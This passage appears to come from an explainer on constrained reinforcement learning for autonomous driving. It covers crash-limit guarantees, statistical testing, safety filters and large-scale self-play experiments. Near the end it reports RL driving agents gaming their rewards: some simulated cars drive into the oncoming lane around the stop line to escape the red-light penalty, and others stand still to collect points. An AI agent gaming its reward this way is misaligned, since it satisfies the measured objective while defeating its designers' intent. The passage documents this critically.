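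A toy driving problem might have 1,000 states, 8 actions, 100 steps and a limit of 2 in 100,000. For the first result, ε has to be small compared with the limit. If ε is 1 in 100,000, the formula gives 8 × 10¹⁹ trips. For the second result, ε affects only the return, which can be as high as 100, so an ε of 1 seems acceptable. The formula still gives 2 × 10²³ trips because ζ is so small.

These numbers are for the hardest problem of that size, and real traffic is probably much easier. But the results match known lower bounds, so no algorithm could do much better in the worst case. The returned policy is also a mixture of all the policies from training, so it has the drawbacks already described.

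*Provably Efficient Representation Learning for Low-Rank CMDPs* (2026) gives a bound that doesn't depend on the number of states, so it also applies when positions and speeds vary continuously. The paper assumes that a limited set of features can describe how the environment changes. The average violation then shrinks in inverse proportion to the fourth root of the number of rounds, so halving it takes 16 times as many rounds.

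The method requires 2H + 1 trips per round, or 201 in the toy problem, and the trips that only gather data for its model don't count towards the violation. Leaving them out is harmless in a simulator, but on a road, a crash on one of those trips would be as bad as a crash on any other.

### Checking a finished policy

Testing one policy takes far less data than proving in advance that learning will find a good one. If the probability of a crash on each trip is p, the chance of completing n trips without a crash is (1 − p)ⁿ, which equals 5% when p is about 3/n. So after n crash-free trips, we can be 95% confident that the crash probability per trip is at most 3/n.

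For a limit of 2 in 100,000, that means 150,000 crash-free trips, or 3.75 million km. With Middle, those trips would take 60,000 hours, or 25 days for 100 cars driving round the clock.

A policy that meets the limit can easily fail this test. Middle crashes half as often as the limit allows, but it has only a 22% chance of completing 150,000 trips without a crash. Even Slow would fail about a quarter of the time. A longer test can allow some crashes and still give 95% confidence. If the test allows at most 12 crashes in 970,000 trips (about 24 million km), Middle would pass about four times in five.

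A large operator can collect this much data from its ordinary service. Waymo's 271 million miles equal about 17 million trips of 25 km. But the calculation assumes that one policy drove all the trips, and a company is likely to update its software several times over that distance. Data from earlier versions are still useful, but they don't strictly show that the latest one meets the limit.

The trips must also resemble those the car will make in service. Testing 150,000 trips on quiet roads would provide little evidence about crash risk in a city centre. If the designer tests a mixture of policies, the test has to include each policy in the proportion in which the mixture uses it.

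### Crashes during training

Even if a policy meets the limit after training, the agent may have crashed thousands of times during training. This doesn't matter much in a simulator, but it rules out many methods for learning on real roads.

Li, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, prove the much stronger result that, with high probability, every policy their algorithm uses during training stays within the limit. They call this zero constraint violation, but it still allows crashes. If the limit is 2 crashes per 100,000 trips, a learner with zero violation could still average 20 crashes per million trips.

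The algorithm needs to start with a policy whose expected cost is known and safely below the limit. Li, Shu and colleagues suggest using a cautious driving controller with hand-written rules and strict speed limits. The algorithm then explores by assuming that both costs and rewards are as high as is consistent with the data so far.

A simplified version for the invented trip shows how slow this can be. Suppose the cars start with Slow, which the engineers know crashes on 2 trips in a million. They know nothing about the new policy they want to try, so they have to assume that it always crashes. With a limit of 20 crashes in a million trips, they can use it on 18 trips in a million, so the fleet has to drive about 5.6 million trips to get 100 trials. If none of the 100 ends in a crash, the engineers can be 95% confident that the new policy crashes on at most 3% of trips, and they can then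 use it on about 1 trip in 1,700.

In practice, engineers would know something about the new policy from simulation, which would speed things up, but the guarantee would then depend on the simulator.

The starting policy's margin below the limit also matters in other methods. *Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety* (2026) compares how much data several safe exploration methods need, and the amount depends on that margin. *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (2026) proves that, on some problems, any algorithm that stays within the limit throughout training must give up some performance, and more when the starting policy's margin or the best available margin is small.

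If the engineers don't know the starting policy's cost, Li, Shu and colleagues' algorithm estimates it cautiously, without exceeding the limit. If the engineers have no safe policy, the algorithm has to find one first, and the total violation then stays below a constant, however long training continues.

Methods that adjust a multiplier offer much less protection during training. In one experiment by Achiam and colleagues, the four-legged robot stayed roughly within its limit until it learned to run, around the 350th update. The multiplier needed to enforce the limit then rose faster than the algorithm could adjust, and the robot went well over its limit. Starting with a very high multiplier kept simpler robots within the limit, but could greatly reduce their reward.

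### Measuring safety during training

One measure of safety during training is the cost rate, the total cost divided by the number of steps. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, object that it doesn't distinguish one long violation from several short ones. In their illustration, two paths have similar total costs, but one stays in a forbidden zone for eight steps in a row and the other for at most three.

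One proposed measure of safety is the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps, as a share of the episode. It is summarized by taking the highest value in each batch of episodes, then averaging these values over the worst tenth of batches in each third of training.

Two algorithms can match on one measure and differ on the other. In one simulated task, CPO and an algorithm that limits the average of the worst outcomes both spent 11% of their training steps in the forbidden zone, but in the last third of training the new measure was 0.20 for CPO and 0.50 for the other algorithm.

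A low value doesn't show that a policy is safe, though. A Lagrangian version of TRPO had the lowest value in the same task, 0.19, because its agent took the shortest route through the forbidden zone. It ended with 9 unsafe steps per episode, against a limit of 5. In another task with a limit of 25, the final policies of all five algorithms exceeded the limit, with costs between 27 and 65.

For driving, the new measure suits a cost that builds up, such as time spent too close to another vehicle. It is less useful for crashes, because a crash that ends the trip is always a run of one step.

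### When no policy meets the limit

Suppose a taxi company has to complete every trip, and a regulator limits the crash risk to 1 in a million. Slow, the safest policy that completes every trip, has twice that risk. No policy meets both requirements, so the constrained problem has no solution for the guarantee to apply to.

A Lagrangian algorithm will still produce a policy. With the earlier step size, the multiplier keeps rising by 200 in every round with Slow. The agent keeps using Slow because travel cost hardly matters at such a high multiplier. Slow may be the most sensible choice, but it still exceeds the limit. A multiplier that keeps rising is one warning sign that no available policy meets the limit, although it can also mean that training is slow.

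If the company may cancel trips, it can always meet the safety constraint. When each cancellation adds 30 to the objective, the solution with the lowest average objective, 21.75, is to cancel half of all trips and use Slow for the rest. The crash probability is then 1 in a million per requested trip. It is still 2 in a million per completed trip, so the cancellations don't make the remaining trips any safer. The regulator therefore has to specify whether the limit applies to requested or completed trips.

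A car that is already moving can't cancel the trip. If every action breaks the safety limit, as with the car sliding on ice, CPO's recovery step doesn't help, because it changes the policy between batches of trips, not during a trip.

### From the simulator to the road

The guarantee carries over to the road only as far as the simulator is accurate. Suppose that at each step, the simulator's next state would differ from the road's with probability at most e. By the union bound, the crash probabilities in the simulator and on the road then differ by at most T × e over T steps. To keep that difference below 1 in 100,000 on a trip of 12,000 steps, e must be below about 0.8 in a billion.

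This level of accuracy is sufficient but not necessary, since many errors are harmless. A small error in the simulated speed of a distant car makes little difference. An error in how often drivers run red lights matters much more, and it may not be obvious until the car has driven a long way.

The mix of trips can also change. If the share of night trips rises from 10% to 30%, the crash probability in the earlier example doubles from 2 to 4 in 100,000, even though the car drives as before. Other drivers may behave differently from those in the simulator, as they did for the cars trained among copies of themselves.

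### Harm that the crash cost leaves out

Even in a perfect simulator, the guarantee covers only the harm that the designer includes in C. If C counts only collisions involving the car itself, the guarantee does not cover collisions that the car causes between other vehicles, for example by braking unnecessarily.

| Policy | Travel cost | Own crashes per million trips | Provoked crashes per million trips |
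|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10.40 | 10 | 0 |
| B | 10.30 | 8 | 12 |

With a limit of 10 per million, both policies are feasible, so the solution is B, which has the lower travel cost but twice as many crashes in total as A. Tightening the limit to 9 rules out A, the policy with fewer crashes, and leaves B as the only feasible choice.

Adding provoked crashes to C would solve this only if the simulator models how drivers react to one another. It is also hard to list every kind of harm in advance, so a designer should examine how the car drives as well as its score.

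### Ruling out risky actions with a model

Some methods check each action before the car takes it. Bouton, Karlsson and colleagues (2019) do this in *Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees for Autonomous Driving* for a simulated car turning left at a junction without traffic lights. The car can brake hard, brake moderately, keep its speed or accelerate.

Before training, they calculate the safety of every action in every state:

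P(s, a) = Σ T(s, a, s′) × max over a′ of P(s′, a′)

P(s, a) is the highest achievable probability of completing the turn without a collision after action a in state s. It is fixed at 1 once the car has completed the turn and 0 after a collision, and the algorithm updates the other values until they stop changing. The agent may then take only actions with P above 0.9999. If there are none, it takes the safest action available. Because this filter handles safety, the reward only needs to encourage speed.

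The calculation requires a finite number of states, so Bouton and colleagues divide positions into steps of 2 metres and vehicle speeds into steps of 2 metres per second. With another car and a pedestrian, this gives about 23 million combinations. They therefore solve the problem separately for the other car and the pedestrian, and allow only actions that are safe enough in both solutions. If no action is, the autonomous car brakes hard, which they say is always safe in this scenario.

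They tested each policy in 10,000 simulated runs:

| Policy | Pedestrian only | Car only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice among permitted actions | 0%, 77 steps | 0%, 76 steps | 0%, 87 steps |
| Hand-written rules | 0.05%, 42 steps | 2.18%, 27 steps | 3.62%, 42 steps |
| Learning with a collision penalty | 0.63%, 23 steps | 0.20%, 15 steps | 0.96%, 22 steps |
| Learning among permitted actions | 0%, 17 steps | 0%, 22 steps | 0%, 28 steps |

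The percentages are collision rates, and the steps are the average time to complete the turn. With the filter, even random driving caused no collisions, so the filter provides the safety and training only makes the car faster. The filter adds little time, and with only a pedestrian to avoid, the filtered agent was the quickest. The agent without a filter was hard to tune, and it stayed parked when the collision penalty was 5, five times the reward for completing the turn.

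By the 3/n rule, 10,000 runs without a collision show with 95% confidence that the collision probability is at most 0.03%. A threshold of 0.9999 allows a collision probability of at most 0.01%, and confirming that would take 30,000 runs without a collision.

Bouton and colleagues say that the trained policy as a whole meets the threshold, but the constraint does not guarantee this. P is calculated on the assumption that the car drives as safely as possible after the action in question, whereas the agent may take another small risk at each later step. If it took a risk of 0.009% at each of 28 steps, the filter would permit every action, and the total risk would be about 0.25%. A stricter threshold for each action would keep the total risk within the intended limit, but the car would drive more slowly.

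The probabilities also come from a model in which the pedestrian walks at about 1 metre per second and the agent knows which way the other car will go. Bouton and colleagues warn that the model has to be conservative for the results to hold in the real world.

### An escape route at every moment

Wang and Althoff, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Automated Vehicles via Online Reachability Analysis*, use a safety layer that involves no probabilities. Every 0.4 seconds, it works out all the places that other vehicles could legally occupy during the next 2 seconds, and which positions the car can reach without entering any of those places. It then changes the agent's planned trajectory as little as possible, so that the car stays within these safe positions and ends in a state from which it can remain safe indefinitely. One such state is being far enough behind the car ahead to stop even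 if that car brakes as hard as it can.

The car therefore always has a fail-safe manoeuvre. If the next calculation finds no safe trajectory, the car continues along the previous one. If it reaches the end of that trajectory without finding a new safe one, an emergency planner brakes or accelerates as hard as possible.

Wang and Althoff call the result legal safety: the car will not cause a collision as long as everyone else obeys the traffic rules. They tested the safety layer on 2,816 scenes of 40 seconds each from recordings of German motorways, with an agent that chose its actions at random:

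| Outcome | Share of scenes |
|---|---|
| No safe trajectory at the start | 17.6% |
| Collision caused by another vehicle | 11.5% |
| Reached the goal | 23.8% |
| Ran out of time | 47.1% |

The car never caused a collision, but it was involved in one in more than a tenth of the scenes. One likely reason is that the other vehicles followed their recorded paths and could not react to a car driving at random. Some scenes had no safe start, perhaps partly because people follow one another closely on motorways.

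Wang and Althoff then trained an agent on the scenes with a feasible start. With the safety layer, it never caused a collision or left the road during training. It also learned much faster than an agent without the layer, which crashed or left the road almost every time in the first third of training.

A simpler safety layer comes from Wang (2022), in *Ensuring Safety of Learning-Based Motion Planners Using Control Barrier Functions*. Let h be the gap to the car ahead minus the safe distance. If the agent's car travels at 30 metres per second, the one ahead at 20, and both can brake at 8 metres per second squared, the safe distance is about 31 metres. With a gap of 43 metres, h is 12. The layer then requires:

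rate of change of h ≥ −3h

The spare distance may shrink by up to 36 metres per second at h = 12 and up to 3 metres per second at h = 1, but it may not shrink at h = 0. If another driver cuts in illegally and the car can't meet all its constraints, the layer first relaxes the constraint for the vehicle behind. It then relaxes the others as little as it can, so that the car gets back to a safe distance quickly.

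This method accounts for the vehicles ahead braking as hard as possible, but not for them changing lanes. That works when the car plans a fraction of a second ahead. When Wang and Althoff extended the planning horizon to as much as 4 seconds, the agent's car caused collisions or left the road more often. With reachability analysis, it did neither at any of the horizons they tested.

However, reachability analysis takes more computing time. The prototype took an average of 473 milliseconds per plan, longer than the 400 milliseconds between plans. Wang and Althoff expect a version written entirely in C++ to be faster.

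The guarantee also depends on accurate sensors and on a model that covers everything the real car can do. In the experiments, the layer allowed for errors of 0.1 metres in position and 0.1 metres per second in speed. For a real car, Wang and Althoff say engineers should check the model against recorded driving data. If the car takes longer to stop on a wet road than the model allows for, a trajectory the layer has approved may still end in a crash.

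## What have driving experiments shown?

Most experiments with constrained driving agents are small. A simulated car learns one manoeuvre, and the researchers test it a few hundred times. The best results without a constraint come from simulations of more than a billion kilometres, so it is hard to tell how much of any difference in crash rates is due to the constraint.

### Lane keeping in a model town

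In 2025, Gao and colleagues trained robot cars to drive by camera in Duckietown, a platform for small self-driving robots. The cars with learned multipliers drove further and crashed less than those with fixed weights, but they exceeded their collision limit.

Gao and colleagues also tried loosening the lane limit from 0.5 to 0.75 decimetres from the centre. The agent then steered left and right less often, strayed further from the centre and covered more distance. So the limit affected the trade-off, even though the agent sometimes exceeded it.

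They then ran the trained policy on a real robot on a small loop, a zig-zag track and a loop with obstacles. They report that it coped with the change in lighting and obstacles and drove smoothly. The paper refers readers to a video of these runs but gives no crash counts, so readers can't tell how often the robot failed.

Gao and colleagues argue that finding good fixed weights usually takes extensive searching, which learned multipliers avoid. But they don't list the fixed weights used in their comparison or say how much they tuned them, so part of the gap could come from badly chosen weights.

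Their limit, one collision in 50 episodes, is also a thousand times looser than the limit of 2 in 100,000 on the invented trip.

### Merging into dense traffic

Li and colleagues developed a method that lets the rider choose a risk level. They tested it on a simulated motorway slip road, where the car starts 80 metres before a 70-metre merge zone. Vehicles start at 17 to 27 metres per second, and the agent chooses twice a second whether to change lanes, speed up, slow down or carry on.

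The reward has one term for safety, one for reaching the goal and one for staying close to the average speed of traffic. The constrained agent therefore has a fixed safety reward as well as a cost limit, so the experiment tests the effect of adding a constraint to a reward that already covers safety.

It also has a shield. Before the car carries out a manoeuvre, a controller predicts where it would lead. If the car would hit another vehicle, the shield replaces the manoeuvre, usually with braking.

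Li and colleagues trained every agent in medium traffic and tested it on 400 merges in each of three traffic densities. The crash counts below are their rounded crash rates multiplied by 400, and the other two columns are averages over the three densities.

| Agent | Crashes in 1,200 merges | Average cost | Time to merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft actor-critic (SAC), no constraint | about 9 | 0.26 | 11.2 s |
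| SAC with constraint | about 5 | 0.13 | 11.5 s |
| SAC with constraint and shield | about 8 | 0.02 | 11.6 s |
| Full method | about 5 | 0.02 | 11.4 s |
| PPO, no constraint | about 11 | 0.02 | 11.6 s |
| Lattice planner, no learning | about 20 | not given | 10.2 s |

SAC is a standard learning algorithm, and the full method also learns from several steps at a time. The first two rows are the fairest comparison because their agents differ only in the constraint. The constraint halved the average cost and added about 0.3 seconds to a merge.

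Whether it also reduced crashes is much less certain. If two agents are equally likely to crash and have 14 crashes between them, a given agent will have nine or more about a fifth of the time. Reliably telling such crash rates apart would take about 8,000 merges per agent.

The cost is a poor guide to crashes here. It includes stand-ins for crashes, such as an occupied target lane, and the shield removed most of these without reducing crashes. PPO's average cost was among the lowest, about the same as the full method's, but PPO had about twice as many crashes.

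With the constraint alone, the agents may not have stayed within their limit either. Their average cost was 0.13 in medium traffic, where they trained, while the rules for turning a rider's preference into a limit never set it above 0.1. The two numbers are not strictly comparable, because the limit applies to a discounted total. Most of the reduction below 0.1 came from the shield.

In a separate test, Li and colleagues varied the limit from 0.001 to 0.1. The average cost changed a lot and the average reward only slightly, which suggests that safety could be improved with little loss of reward in this task. Both were best at 0.01, because training was slow with the strictest limit and unstable with loose ones. A rider who asks for a more aggressive car might therefore just get one that is less well trained.

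All of these crash rates are far above those on real roads. At about 22 metres per second, a merge covers roughly 250 metres, so five crashes in 1,200 merges is one every 60 km. Human drivers have about one police-reportable crash per 400,000 km in the places where IIHS compared them with Waymo. Merging is harder than most driving, but that can't explain a crash rate more than 6,000 times higher.

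### Choosing among safe manoeuvres

In *Learning to Drive Safely with Hybrid Options*, De Cooman and Suykens (2025) trained agents to drive on a simulated three-lane motorway among cars that followed fixed rules, and no agent crashed in their experiments. The reward was a weighted sum of four penalties, for following too closely, driving at the wrong speed, drifting from the lane centre and not keeping right, with an extra penalty for a collision.

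That looks like the single-sum design, but the weights do little of the work of preventing crashes. The agent can choose only actions that leave enough room to stop:

gap + (speed of car ahead)² / 2b − (speed of car behind)² / 2b > safe gap

The hardest braking both cars can manage is b, and the current gap must also be larger than the safe one. With 50 metres between two cars driving at 25 metres per second, the condition holds for any safe gap below 50 metres. If the car behind speeds up to 30 metres per second and b is 8 metres per second squared, the left side of the condition falls to about 33 metres.

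The "options" in the title are manoeuvres that last several steps, such as a lane change of about five seconds. The agent can start a manoeuvre only if it looks safe, and abandons it as soon as it no longer does. In the hybrid version, the agent sets its speed freely but changes lanes only through these manoeuvres.

De Cooman and Suykens trained ten policies for each of four designs. The hybrid design had the highest and steadiest rewards, and it changed lanes more smoothly than an agent that steered freely, whose lane changes were often too abrupt. All four designs drove better than a cautious rule-based driver, including in denser traffic than they had trained in.

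The experiment shows that an agent can learn to drive efficiently inside strict safety bounds, at least when the other cars behave predictably. Every learned policy had the same bounds, so the experiment didn't test how well a penalty alone would work.

As in constrained Q-learning, the agents that choose manoeuvres exclude unsafe ones during learning as well as afterwards.

### Constraints that conflict

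Adding a constraint can make a car less safe if it limits the wrong thing. *Infeasible optimization problems and the hierarchical augmented Lagrangian method in imitation learning* (2026) shows this with a toy car that learns by copying a demonstration driver. One constraint limits acceleration, including braking, and the other requires the car to brake for a visible pedestrian. The car can't satisfy both if it sees the pedestrian late.

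| Policy | Collision rate |
|---|---|
| Demonstration driver | 18% |
| Acceleration limit only | 31% |
| Both constraints, equal priority | 14% |
| Both constraints, pedestrian first | 0% |

With only the acceleration limit, the car couldn't brake hard enough and hit more pedestrians than the driver it had copied. Giving the two constraints equal priority helped only a little. A designer who limits harsh braking for passengers' comfort or to save fuel should therefore let the car exceed that limit in an emergency.

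Newer papers mostly build on the Lagrangian method. *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (2025), which combines constrained learning with a planner, calls this method the most commonly used approach. *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (2026) describes a variant in which the multiplier depends on the state instead of being the same everywhere. The penalty for crash risk can then be high next to a parked bus, where a child may step out, and low on an empty road.

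*Risk-Aware Decision-Making for Autonomous Overtaking* (2026) trains its agent on journeys simulated by a learned model of traffic. According to the paper, its Lagrangian training ensures that the agent strictly adheres to the safety constraints. This claim is too strong for the method in general, because the robot cars in Duckietown were trained similarly and exceeded their limit. A learned model adds another source of error, because the agent can only learn to avoid crashes that the model simulates.

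In 2024, Zhou and colleagues, some of them at Nuro, tested their constrained algorithm, Objective Suppression, on Nuro's own data and on a real fleet. The algorithm gives less weight to the driving task when a safety estimate worsens. A related method, CIMRL, adds a recovery policy to bring the car back to safety.

### A billion kilometres without a constraint

*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest evidence against the need for a constraint. The Apple team's simulator, Gigaflow, trains cars by self-play, in which all the traffic consists of copies of the same learning agent.

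The reward is a weighted sum. Simulated drivers gain points for reaching their goals and for driving straight along the centre of the lane, and lose points for collisions, running red lights or stop signs, and accelerating too sharply. The weights differ between drivers, and each driver observes its own. Some drive cautiously, many will run a red light, and a few will drive against the traffic.

A full training run covers 1.6 billion km, or 9,500 years of driving, and takes less than ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors. It costs less than $8,000, at under $5 per million km. By comparison, each agent in the merging study trained for half a million steps, or about 70 hours of driving.

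Large-scale training helps with the shortage of crashes described earlier. If the cars had crashed only once every 3 million km from the start, training would still have included more than 500 crashes. Once an agent drives well, it learns little from uneventful kilometres, so Cusumano-Towner and colleagues also discard up to 80% of the data and keep the steps where the result was better or worse than the agent predicted.

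After training, they set every car's weights to put safety first and let the cars drive among themselves. The cars averaged more than 3 million km between incidents, which include collisions and leaving the road. That would be about 8 incidents per million of the invented 25 km trips, slightly fewer than Middle's 10 crashes. So an agent with no crash limit has reached the kind of crash rate that a limit would be set to ensure, at least in simulation.

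The result depends heavily on the test, as these distances show:

| Driver and test | Distance per incident |
|---|---|
| Gigaflow among careful copies of itself | over 3 million km |
| People in the US, police-reported crashes | 829,000 km |
| People in San Francisco, wider count of crashes | 24,800 km |
| Gigaflow in recorded scenes, avoidable and at fault | under 900 km |
| Gigaflow in recorded scenes, every collision | under 24 km |

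Cusumano-Towner and colleagues give the first three figures. The last two follow from their results on Waymax, a simulator that starts from scenes Waymo's cars recorded. The policy had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes, each shorter than 100 metres.

The lowest figure makes Gigaflow look worse than it is. More than half of those collisions were unavoidable because of something a simulated car did, such as swerving into Gigaflow's car, and another 42% happened because the scene began with a collision. The researchers judged the other five to be avoidable and Gigaflow's fault. Five collisions in at most 4,400 km is still thousands of times the rate when Gigaflow drives among copies of itself. The recorded scenes are probably harder than average driving because they contain a lot of merging and turning, but the gap may also exist because cars trained together can come to rely on each other's habits.

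Measuring such rare crashes is difficult even in a simulator. The team found that software errors eventually accounted for most of the remaining incidents. The simulator recorded some cars as leaving the road when they touched a gap in the map less than a millimetre wide. During training, it therefore treats any point within 15 centimetres of the road as on the road. A constrained agent would need the same corrections, because every false incident would raise its multiplier and make it drive more cautiously than the limit requires.

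All of these experiments took place in simulation. The agents received the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles, with some noise, and did not have to recognise the vehicles in camera images.

### Repeating the result

In 2026, Sisask et al. tried to build a similar system for the streets of Tartu, Estonia. Their networks were a tenth of the size, and they trained each one for 8 to 10 days on a single graphics processor.

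The crash penalty in their reward can be small. The agent earns 0.25 points for each waypoint it reaches, and waypoints are about five seconds apart. A collision at 10 metres per second subtracts at most 2 points, which is what the agent earns in about 40 seconds of driving. But when the collision weight is at least 0.5, a crash also ends the run, so the agent loses everything it could have earned afterwards.

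Their better network had about as few collisions as Gigaflow's on three sets of routes in CARLA. It collided in 2.2% of the Waymax scenes, against 0.43% for Gigaflow's. Their other network collided in 4.3%, although it had trained on 630 years of driving and the better one on 57, so the extra experience did not make up for the worse network.

Each simulated driver has its own collision weight, so the experiment also gives a rare measurement of how that weight affects crashes. Drivers with a weight below 0.1 made up a tenth of the traffic. If the weight made no difference, at least one of them would be involved in 19% of collisions, but the actual share was 49%. The other driver's caution made little difference, perhaps because there is a limit to what one driver can do to avoid a crash.

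Gigaflow's cars achieved the figure of 3 million km when every other driver also had safety-first weights. An equally careful car would crash more often among less careful drivers.

Cars with a very low penalty weight for hitting the edge of the road left the road more often, but above 0.25 the weight had no visible effect. Similarly, a wide range of crash prices leads to Middle on the invented trip. The behavior across such a range may not be what the designer wants, and Sisask et al. conclude that their collision and off-road rates are still too high for real roads.

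Some cars also avoided the penalty for running a red light. The simulator applied it when a car crossed the stop line, but the line covered only the car's own side of the road. In 16% of the red-light violations that the researchers examined, the car had moved into the oncoming lane and driven around the line. A constraint that counted stop-line crossings would also have missed these violations, so the car would have stayed within its limit.

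### A simple reward against hand-written rules

CaRL, the 2025 agent that Jaeger and colleagues reward for completing its route, also relies on a large amount of training. On 36 simulated routes of 1 to 2 km, its average driving score was 31 out of 100 after 10 million training steps and 64 after 300 million. The score combines the share of the route completed with deductions for collisions and other violations. Roach, the older agent with the more elaborate reward, scored 22.

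Which reward scored higher depended on the batch size. With small batches of data, Roach's reward gave a score of 34 and the simple one 21. With batches four times larger, the score under Roach's reward fell to 2 and the score under the simple reward rose to 38. Under Roach's reward, the cars had stopped driving on many routes because they could earn points for position and direction while standing still. This is the same behaviour as Parked, though nobody designed Roach's reward to favour it.

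A planner with hand-written rules still beat CaRL, scoring 73 and having half as many collisions with vehicles for the distance driven (0.18 against 0.36). But CaRL drove 31% faster, averaging 16.4 km/h against 12.5, which saves about 1.7 minutes on a 1.5 km route. Which of them drove better depends on how many minutes of travel time a collision is worth, and the driving score sets that trade-off with weights chosen for a benchmark.

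The comparison is also uneven because the rule-based planner had advance information about which kind of dangerous situation was coming. On nuPlan, a benchmark based on recorded traffic, a different rule-based planner had a much smaller lead over CaRL, with collision scores of 98.1 and 97.9 out of 100 in two kinds of traffic, compared with 97.4 and 97.1 for CaRL.

### What newer systems change

Later self-play projects mostly try to make the training traffic more realistic. *TerraZero* (2026) points out that Gigaflow used only synthetic maps and that all its road users moved in the same way. In *SHRED* (2026), vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists have separate rewards and rules of motion. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) trains directly from images. It uses a form of imitation instead of reinforcement learning, because trial and error would take too much data for a network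 of that size.

Cornelisse and colleagues warn that cars trained only among copies of themselves can develop driving conventions that are effective but alien to people. That would explain why training on three hours of human driving data cut the collisions their cars caused by more than two thirds. The data may have taught the cars what other drivers expect. A higher crash penalty or a stricter limit on crash risk would not teach them this if every car in the simulator shared the same odd habits.

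At least one company combines self-play with a separate safety check. PlusAI (2026), which develops self-driving trucks, says that its learned planner proposes several trajectories and that a layer called Guardrails screens them for collisions before the truck commits to one. Guardrails resembles the bounds in the motorway experiment more than a limit on crash probability, because it blocks actions that look dangerous now but does not set how often the truck may crash over a million trips.

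### A fairer comparison

A constrained agent tries many crash penalties during a single training run, while an agent with a fixed penalty keeps its designer's first guess. Li and colleagues, for example, tested four cost limits but kept the safety reward constant. To compare the designs fairly, researchers would train agents at many fixed penalties, using the same total computing time, and plot crashes against travel time for all the agents.

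Researchers could also train a new agent using the final multiplier from the constrained run as a fixed penalty. If the new agent drives just as well, the constraint was mainly a convenient way to find the penalty. If it does worse, raising the penalty gradually must have helped in itself, perhaps by letting the agent learn to drive before crashes were heavily penalized. This test would not work for agents that have to mix policies to meet their limit, because no fixed penalty selects the right mixture.

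Nearly all of these experiments leave fuel out of the objective. The lane-keeping agent is trained to maximise distance, the merging agent to match the speed of traffic and the motorway agent to drive at the speed limit. CaRL's reward does not even include a term for time, because Jaeger and colleagues rely on discounting to make the agent drive quickly. The truck studies combine time and energy in one sum, but that sum also includes a penalty for collisions. None of these experiments therefore tests minimising time and fuel together under a separate crash limit.

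Gigaflow's penalty for sharp acceleration probably saves some fuel as a side effect. It has no effect on a car that cruises steadily at high speed, where air drag uses most of the energy.
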